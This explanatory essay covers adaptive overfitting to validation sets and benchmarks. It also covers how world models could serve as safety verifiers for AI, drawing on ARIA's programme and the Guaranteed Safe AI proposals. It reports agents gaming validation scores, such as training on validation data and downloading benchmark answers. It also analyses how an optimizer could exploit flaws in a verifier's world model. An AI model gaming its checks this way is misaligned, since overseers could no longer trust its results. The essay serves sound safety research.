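**Similar predictions.** Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from a large random hyperparameter search and from an architecture search on CIFAR-10 also made very similar predictions.

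When models are similar, testing a new one partly repeats an earlier test. For 50,000 images and models of typical accuracy, the usual calculation gives a limit of 257,397 models, all fixed in advance, before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point reaches 5%. Accounting for similarity raises that limit about fourfold.

Four times as many models sounds like a lot, but inflation grows so slowly with the number of fixed candidates that this improves the guaranteed accuracy by only about 5%. The effect on typical inflation is larger. For models of equal accuracy, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. By the formula for correlated scores, this cuts the selection effect by a bit more than a third. (A stronger version of the result allows far more models, but Arora and Zhang object that it assumes independent mistakes on hard images,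 which is difficult to verify.)

The candidates people usually submit are similar to each other, but a scorer cannot rely on this. Two random labelings, for example, agree on only half the cases, so their errors are uncorrelated.

With 1,000 possible labels per image, a random guess is nearly always wrong, and a search can learn little from the score about which guesses were right. Feldman and colleagues prove that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the labels needs at least about m times as many queries to inflate the score by the same amount with m classes as with two.

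Real attackers know something about the labels, so Feldman and colleagues started from an ordinary ImageNet model. They concentrated on the images where it was least confident and considered only its top two guesses for each, which turns most of the problem back into a choice between two labels. With 5,000 queries, their best attack inflated accuracy by about 3 points. With the same number of queries and no prior knowledge, the simple majority vote would gain about 7 points on 50,000 yes-or-no cases.

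So having many classes helps limit overfitting, though less than the theory for an ignorant attacker suggests. This is consistent with the weaker adaptive overfitting that Schröder and colleagues found on datasets with more than two classes, but it can't explain the mild overfitting in Kaggle's two-class competitions.

**Forgetting.** Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe an analyst by a state that changes with each new answer and determines the next query. In one version, the influence of the past shrinks by at least a factor λ at every step. Their limit on the error, leaving out constants and minor terms, is

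√(K d ln t / n), with K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ)

where t is the number of queries and d is how many numbers each answer contains. K acts as an effective memory. It is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. For a fixed λ, the number of queries enters only through its logarithm, as it does for candidates chosen in advance. A second version covers analysts who anchor on early answers and react less and less to new ones. The framework also includes gradient descent in some settings, which may help explain why it overfits less than its adaptivity would allow.

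Arora and Zhang call the idea that researchers forget older results interesting but apparently untestable. The idea is easier to check for search programs. Bayesian optimization uses all its past scores, and a coding agent can reread its whole log, so neither obviously loses older results. If these searches overfit only mildly, the reason is probably something other than forgetting.

Arora and Zhang apply the counting bound to published networks by counting the bits needed to describe each one. The description only has to let a competent reader train a network that performs equally well from a new random starting point, so it can leave out the weights. Including millions of weights would take millions of bits and make the bound useless.

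How much a description has to spell out depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert who knew the whole field on the day the test set was created and has been asleep ever since. This expert understands "momentum 0.9" because the technique is older than ImageNet. But the description can't just say "use batch normalization". It has to explain the method, which came later and may have become popular because it did well on ImageNet.

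The description of ResNet-152, one of the hand-designed networks in the ImageNet replication, came to 426 bits, about as much as 53 characters of ordinary computer text. The network's measured error, the share of images whose right label was not among its top five guesses, was 4.49%. Its true error should then be at most 7.39%, with 95% confidence. The simple formula above would allow 5.5 points of inflation instead of 2.9, but Arora and Zhang use a tighter version that takes advantage of the low error rate. If the sleeping expert has never heard of AlexNet, the description grows to 729 bits and the limit to 8.49%. A less favourable way of counting English words raises them to 1,032 bits and 9.49%.

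The approach is attractive because its limits hold no matter how many teams tested models on ImageNet in the meantime. The limits are still rather loose, since an error of 7.39% would be 65% higher than the measured error. They may also be somewhat optimistic, because people write the descriptions by hand and decide what the expert would understand.

### Millions of hyperparameters

Hyperparameter tuning usually involves only a few settings, whose values can capture little information about the validation data. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization* (Cherian, Taube and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason that tuning a single penalty does not overfit the validation set, while tuning thousands of hyperparameters can.

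In *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019) tuned more than 50 million hyperparameters on a dataset of just 50 training and validation images from CIFAR-10. The hyperparameters were weight decay strengths, one for each weight in AlexNet. Weight decay is a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, and normally one number sets its strength for the whole network.

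Their method computes the gradient of the validation loss with respect to all the hyperparameters at once, by working out how a small change in each one would alter the trained weights. The tuned network classified every validation image correctly and did much worse on the test set. The researchers intended this overfitting as a check that their optimizer was powerful enough. A language model with 13 million separate penalties also overfit its ten validation sequences.

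A gradient can reveal far more about the validation data than an accuracy score, so counting queries would miss the problem here. An accuracy on 50 images has only 51 possible values, so one score conveys fewer than six bits. A gradient contains a separate number for every hyperparameter, so a single query returns 50 million numbers. In Zrnic and Hardt's formula, d is 1 for the accuracy score and 50 million for the gradient. Differentiable architecture search also uses gradients, but with far fewer adjustable values.

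However, having many hyperparameters isn't enough to cause overfitting to the validation set. The table shows two larger experiments by Lorraine and colleagues. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Experiment | Hyperparameters tuned | Validation result | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, without tuning | 0 | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, with a learned way of altering the training images | 6,659 | 95.1% | 94.6% |
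| Language-model perplexity | 7 | 69.22 | 66.40 |
| Language-model perplexity | 1,691,951 | 68.18 | 66.14 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement carried over to the test set. In the language model, increasing the number of hyperparameters from seven to 1.7 million improved validation perplexity by 1.04 and test perplexity by 0.26, so only a quarter of the gain carried over.

Theory gives some reason to expect this. In *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Architecture Search with Train-Validation Split*, Oymak, Li and Soltanolkotabi (2021) study searches where every candidate can fit its training data perfectly, so training error can't be used to tell good architectures from bad ones. They prove that the validation loss and its gradients still stay close to their true values, given a nearly minimal number of validation cases. For searches over activation functions, they show that gradient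 descent finds the best combination of model and architecture. These guarantees require enough validation data for the search, and 50 images are far too few for 50 million hyperparameters.

Lorraine and colleagues conclude that holding back the customary 10% of the data for validation works well when there are few hyperparameters. When there are many, they recommend using a much larger validation set and then retraining the final model on all the data, so that the held-back part isn't wasted.

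### Passing on a strategy in 32 tokens

The idea that successful strategies have short descriptions is hard to test on people, who can't forget what they have seen. A language-model agent can start again with an empty memory. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used this to test the idea directly, with Claude Opus playing every role:

1. An explorer repeatedly edits a training program, trains a model and asks for its validation score. It cannot see the validation examples.
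2. Each time the explorer reaches a new best score, a compressor reads the records of its work and summarizes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, gets only the summary, the training data and some starter code. It writes its own program and trains a model, without access to any validation scores.
4. The researchers compare the two models on the validation set. They also score models on a holdout set that none of the agents ever used.

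The eight tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and training a language model, an image generator and a reward model. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 cases, and the language-model task used 5 million tokens.

The explorers ran for up to several hundred iterations, and their validation and holdout results stayed close throughout on all eight tasks. With 32-token summaries, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 improvements. Summaries of 64 tokens gave the same total. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summaries left out important details.

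The reproducers needed the summaries to do well. With a blank summary, they only reached about the level of the explorer's first attempt. In one language-model experiment, the researchers gradually shortened the summary of a strategy with about 30 unusual choices. Performance held steady down to 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8, when the summary lost the batch size and two details of the architecture.

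With a 5% tolerance, though, this test would miss overfitting by a point or two. On CIFAR-10, where the explorers reached about 94%, a reproducer could score 4.7 points lower and still pass. The close match between validation and holdout results is therefore better evidence that the explorers did not overfit much.

The counting bound is also weak here. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token summaries that the limit is about 20 points with 5,000 cases. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, since most strings of tokens are nonsense that no compressor would write. The bound applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

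A more basic problem is that Claude, unlike Arora and Zhang's sleeping expert, has presumably learned from many papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including techniques that became standard because they scored well on those benchmarks. A few tokens can invoke this knowledge, so the length of a summary may not reflect how much the model already knew about a public benchmark before the experiment. Bertran and colleagues also worry that the model may have memorized validation examples. Their artificial gene-expression dataset is the best protection because it was generated for the experiment. All four improvements on it were reproduced from 32 tokens.

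### One bit per query

In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues limited the explorer's feedback after each query to whether the new model beat the previous best. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which also reports the new score after an improvement.

On holdout data, the explorers that received only yes-or-no answers did as well as, or slightly better than, those that saw full scores in all eight tasks. The exact scores apparently helped little, perhaps because useful changes had effects large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

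One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own model. The researchers allowed 50 queries and at most seven improvements. The first query always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. By the seventh improvement, the explorer's feedback consists of the positions of the other six among the remaining 49 queries, which has about 14 million possibilities, or 24 bits. The counting bound then limits the error, with the 5% risk of failure divided equally among the seven improvements.

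The first two rows below are the published figures for 5,000 cases. The other two use the same formula for a longer search and for one that receives exact accuracies.

| Feedback | Possible histories | Largest error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per query, at the first improvement | 1 | 2.4 points |
| One bit per query, at the seventh improvement in 50 queries | 14 million | 4.7 |
| One bit per query, at the seventh improvement in 1,000 queries | About 10^15 | 6.4 |
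| Exact accuracy, at the 50th query | About 10^181 | 21 |

Making twenty times as many queries raises the limit by less than two points, while returning exact scores instead of one-bit answers raises it by 16. Without the cap on improvements, 1,000 one-bit answers could convey almost 1,000 bits, and the limit would be about 26 points. Both budgets have to be fixed before the search starts, because choosing them afterwards to make the limit look good would invalidate it.

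For the five classification tasks, a tighter formula that allows for accuracies far from 50% gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The measured gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points. The largest gap looks too big to be sampling error alone with validation sets of this size, so the search may have overfit slightly, though the gap stayed within the limit.

### Agents with the validation data in hand

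If validation-specific gains don't fit into a short summary, a reproducer should lose them. To test this, Bertran and colleagues needed agents that overfit, so they gave explorers the labelled validation examples and told them that their sole objective was to maximize validation accuracy. On some tasks they also made overfitting easier, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabelling a tenth of the data.

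The explorers trained on the validation examples, either by mixing them into the training data or by using them for a final round of training. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers working from 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer's result on every one of those 38. They also failed on 6 of the other 64, so a failed reproduction is a warning sign of overfitting but not proof.

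This caught blatant exploitation very well. It is weaker evidence about what makes agents overfit, because access and instructions changed together on every task, and the amount and quality of the data changed on several. Training on the validation set is also the crudest way to exploit it, and comparing the model's validation and holdout scores would have exposed it just as well.

The experiment did not test the intermediate case of an agent that sees only scores but is determined to raise them by any means. If such an agent could submit files of predictions, it could use the majority vote without seeing the validation examples. The agents that saw only scores had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches, so we can't infer from their good behaviour whether a more determined agent would do this. With one-bit feedback, 5,000 cases and the same budgets, the 4.7-point limit would also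 hold for that agent, as long as it had no other source of information about the validation data.

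## What carries over to a world model used as a verifier

The limits on what a search can learn from its scores cover only sampling error, but a world model can also have systematic error. This matters because some researchers want people to check powerful AI systems against a world model before letting those systems act.

### The proposals

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such proposals, each of which combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by limiting the probability of a certain harm. The verifier determines whether an output meets the specification in the world model, and with what certainty. The AI system that produced the output can remain a black box.

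They argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A self-driving car that drives safely for a million miles probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A world model makes assumptions explicit, including the assumption that conditions won't change, so people can examine them.

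The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024 through a £59 million programme that ends in late 2027. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and the programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for systems in which software controls physical processes. The programme's near-term work therefore mostly concerns software, which is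 much easier to model than a city or a hospital.

### What a query returns

Suppose an optimizer proposes a controller for a power grid, and the specification forbids blackouts over the next 24 hours. The answer to this query could take three forms:

- a proof that no sequence of events allowed by the model leads to a blackout
- an upper bound on the probability of a blackout, such as 1 in 10,000
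- a failure rate over simulated runs, such as 3 blackouts in 10,000 runs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and think that strong guarantees require at least level 8, where people know how much the verifier has not covered after a finite time. Learned video models currently provide a plain failure rate over simulated runs, which falls short of level 8. Quevedo and colleagues built a system that runs a policy many times inside a video model and uses a second learned model to judge whether each video shows success. An optimizer could exploit mistakes in either model.

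Finding a proof can also take many attempts. Ammann wants AI agents to search for certificates, which are mathematical objects that imply the desired property and are much easier to check than to find. When an attempt fails, the tools would return a counterexample for the agents to use in their next attempt.

### Comparing the conditions

The next table compares this setting with the three bodies of evidence.

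| Condition | Tuning | Reused benchmarks | Optimizing against a learned model | Verifying world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | Usually 30 to 2,000 | Thousands, spread over many teams | Often many thousands, from one optimizer | Whatever the computing budget allows, unless someone sets a limit |
| Range of candidates | Settings or pipelines from a fixed menu | Models that people built for the task | Any policy the network can represent | Any policy or plan the optimizer can write |
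| Similarity of candidates | High | High | High at first, then lower as the policy changes | Unknown, and the optimizer can make it low |
| What each answer reveals | One noisy score | One score, often rounded | A predicted outcome for every step, sometimes a gradient | Anything from one bit to a full counterexample |
| Access to the scorer's internals | Usually none | None while the labels stay hidden | Often complete | Undecided |
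| Kind of error | Mostly sampling | Mostly sampling | Mostly systematic | Systematic, plus sampling error if the answer comes from simulated runs |

A world model used as a verifier most resembles the learned models that optimizers have exploited, both in the candidates it evaluates and in the errors it makes. But its designers have more control over the other conditions. They can limit the number of queries, return one bit per query, and deny the optimizer access to the model's internals.

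Some of these precautions conflict with other aims of the proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to interpret and audit the world model, but an optimizer that can read the same model can look for flaws without making any queries. Counterexamples help an agent fix a design, but they also show it which failures the model can detect. A one-bit answer would reveal far less, but it would also slow an honest search for a safe design.

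### New runs from old data

A simulator can produce new runs on demand, whereas the Adult search had to reuse the same 500 records. But a simulator still isn't an unlimited source of validation data. Wu and Zhou (2017), in *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty*, explain why for simulations used to choose among designs, such as ways of managing an inventory.

The simulator needs probabilities, such as how often customers place orders, and engineers estimate them from a limited amount of real data. If R is the number of simulated runs and N the number of real observations, the variance of a design's score is roughly

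A/R + B/N

where A reflects the randomness of the runs and B the effect of errors in the estimated probabilities. More runs shrink only the first term. If the estimated probabilities happen to make the wrong design look best, even infinitely many runs will select that design.

An optimizer can overfit those real observations just as it can overfit a validation set. Suppose a driving simulator replays 1,000 recorded traffic situations with small random variations that never change the outcome, and every candidate policy fails in 1% of all real situations. With enough runs, a candidate's simulated failure rate settles at its failure rate on the 1,000 recordings. If a million candidates fail independently, about 43 will fail on none of the recordings. Those 43 would never fail in the simulator, however many runs they received, but each would still fail 1% of the time on the road.

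This is sampling error in the recordings, but it behaves like systematic error to someone who can only order more runs. New recordings would expose it, but they wouldn't help with conditions the simulator can't represent, such as ice on the road. *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection* (2025) studies how to divide a limited budget between real data and simulation. Wu and Zhou also require a wider margin before declaring one design better than another. In one of their examples, a method that ignored errors in the estimated probabilities would have picked the worse of two designs early on, while their method waited for more data.

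### Two errors, one search

In the example below, every candidate truly fails 1% of the time, and the verifier estimates each candidate's failure rate from 10,000 simulated runs, so a candidate fails 100 times on average. The middle columns show the lowest failure rate that luck alone should produce in a search if the candidates' runs are independent.

The last column gives the chance that a random search has tried at least one candidate that exploits a flaw in the world model. The calculation assumes that one candidate in 100,000 exploits the flaw, and that doing so hides all of that candidate's failures.

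| Candidates tried | Lowest apparent failure rate, 10,000 runs each | Lowest apparent failure rate, 1,000,000 runs each | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 0.97% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.59% | 0.96% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56% | 0.95% | Over 99.9% |

Going from a thousand candidates to a million makes the luckiest one look only slightly safer. If the safety limit were 0.6%, that candidate would probably pass with 10,000 runs and fail with a million runs. Giving only the winner 10,000 fresh runs also solves the problem and takes much less computation. Those runs should show a failure rate of about 1%.

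Neither remedy works against the flaw. A candidate that exploits it shows no failures in 10,000 runs and none in the next 10,000. Standard statistics would then put its failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but that bound applies only to the model, and the failure rate in the real world could be far higher. Because no candidate comes close to zero failures by luck, the search will choose a candidate that exploits the flaw whenever it has tried one.

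A guided search can find the flaw much sooner than a random search if partial exploits also raise the score. Suppose the flaw requires five settings, each with ten possible values, of which only one works. A random candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting all five right. If each correct setting hides a fifth of the failures, a search that changes one setting at a time needs at most about 50 queries, provided it can measure each improvement reliably.

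In this case, more runs per candidate make the problem worse. They protect against selecting lucky candidates, but they also help the optimizer detect the small improvements that lead to the flaw. With 10,000 runs, the first improvement, from 1% to 0.8%, is only about 1.5 standard errors and is easy to miss. With a million runs, it is about 15 standard errors.

If the flaw appears only when all five settings are right, the scores can't guide the search towards it, so a guided search loses its advantage. An optimizer might still find the flaw by reading the model or by knowing where similar models usually fail. The coding agents that downloaded benchmark answers, for example, didn't find the answers by following small improvements in their scores.

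Verification does have one advantage over tuning, which is that a search can stop as soon as a candidate passes. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, partly to relieve this pressure to optimize. Whether stopping helps depends on how rare safe candidates are. For a random search that stops at the first pass, and in which only safe candidates and exploits can pass:

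chance that the first pass is an exploit = e / (e + s)

Here e is the share of candidates that exploit a flaw and s is the share that are truly safe. If e is 1 in 100,000, the chance that a passing candidate exploits a flaw is 0.1% when one candidate in 100 is safe, and 99% when only one in 10 million is. A verifier is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where safe solutions are rarer than ways to fool the model. Limiting the search budget wouldn't change these chances, but the search would more often end without any candidate passing.

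### Rankings and thresholds

Much of the reassurance about reusing benchmarks comes from evidence that model rankings stay stable, which is enough for someone who only wants the best classifier. Studies of world models often rely on stable rankings too.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy. The main comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The model ranked the policies accurately. Its predicted success rates rose with the real ones but were too low.

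An error in that direction is safer than the excessive optimism of some earlier models, but it shows that even the direction of the bias varies between models, so no standard correction works for all of them.

A safety check needs the actual failure rate. Suppose three policies fail 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the time, and the world model misses nine in ten of each policy's failures. It then estimates their failure rates as 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.2%. These estimates rank the policies correctly and have a correlation of 1 with the true rates, but all three policies pass a safety limit of 0.3% that their true rates exceed.

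*GigaWorld-1* (2026) notes that an evaluator should preserve a policy's risk profile as well as rankings and success rates, but one of its key measures is the correlation between predicted and real success rates, and a correlation can't detect the problem in this example.

For policies similar to those in real trials, one can use the trials to estimate the bias and correct for it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a modelling error. An optimizer is likely to produce such a policy, so the simulator's ranking may be wrong as well as its scores.

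Average errors are no more reassuring than rankings. A world model could predict the failure rates of 999 policies exactly and predict 0% for a 1,000th that always fails. Its average error would be only 0.1 points, but an optimizer looking for the lowest failure rate could easily select that last policy. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall bias, as in *DreamTrue*, where the improved model had almost no overall bias but an average error of 7.1 points.

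Rare and severe failures are the hardest to check. If a policy injures someone once in 10,000 runs, 80 real trials have a 99% chance of missing it, and 1,600 trials have an 85% chance. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million real trials without an injury. Such trials are difficult and dangerous, which is a good reason to want a world model, but it also means that nobody can directly compare the model's predictions with reality for the failures that matter most. A success rate also ignores severity, since it counts a dropped cup and a crushed hand as one failure each.

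Finding failures is a more promising use. The Gemini Robotics team generated scenes containing hazards and watched what a policy did in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on scissors lying on the keyboard. The team then reproduced these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A person can confirm a predicted failure with one careful experiment like this, but no comparable experiment can confirm that a policy will never fail.

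### Proofs and conservative models

Supporters of verification can reply that much of this concerns simulated runs, and that a valid proof avoids sampling error because it covers every case the model allows. If a search tries a million policies and finds a proof for one, the proof is as good as if that policy had been the first one tried. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David "davidad" Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that feedback from a trusted proof checker is much harder for AI to "reward hack" because a program has to be correct in all cases, not just test cases.

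This argument is strong where the world consists of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Proofs about compiled code leave relatively little room for a mistaken model, because they concern the instructions the computer will run. They still assume that the hardware works as designed, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

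For the physical world, the usual suggestion is a conservative model, also called a sound overapproximation. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann explains that such a model doesn't have to be exact. For example, it might bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. A proof then has to work for every temperature below 50, and its conclusion holds in reality as long as the true temperature stays in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, by listing things people might do and requiring the policy to be safe for each.

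It is hard to make the model wide enough to include everything that could happen but narrow enough for useful policies to pass. A model in which anything can happen is conservative, but no policy could pass. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the original paper took shape, dismisses the idea that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asks how anyone would build one for human psychology. That question has no good answer yet, although it is much less of a problem for a railway signal or a firewall.

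An optimizer can also exploit an assumption in a conservative model. Suppose the 50-degree limit comes from years of records, all made while a cooling system was running. If the model treats the limit as a fact about the building, a policy that saves energy by switching off the cooling will pass, with a valid proof that the building never overheats. The proof assumes a limit that may not hold once the cooling is off. Ammann writes in the programme thesis that more powerful proof search concentrates trust in the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit those most carefully.

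Andrew Dickson makes a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used a formal tool to check software that helped land the Perseverance rover, but the check covered only errors in the program. Software accounts for about 20% of a Mars mission's risk of failure, according to one analysis Dickson cites, so a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80% unchanged. He also argues that accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a human body, may be as hard to obtain as the model.

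Dalrymple and colleagues reply that verification can take uncertainty about the model into account. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy with a proof of safety in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this is 90% for 1,000 steps but 37% for 10,000. The calculation also needs an ε that holds for the chosen policy. If people estimate ε from ordinary policies, an optimizer may choose a policy that spends most of its time where the model is wrong.

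*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning models whose error people can measure. The measured error would apply to an optimized policy only if the measurements covered the situations that policy reaches, and people may not know what those are until the search has finished.

Monitoring offers some protection after a policy starts to act. If observations don't fit the world model, a simpler and more trusted system can take over. The guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring checks whether the model still holds, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee seems too harsh. For example, if a temperature sensor detected that the building had passed 50 degrees, the backup system could turn the cooling back on. But monitoring only works if the sensors measure the right thing and the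 backup system has time to act, so it does little against a sudden, irreversible failure.
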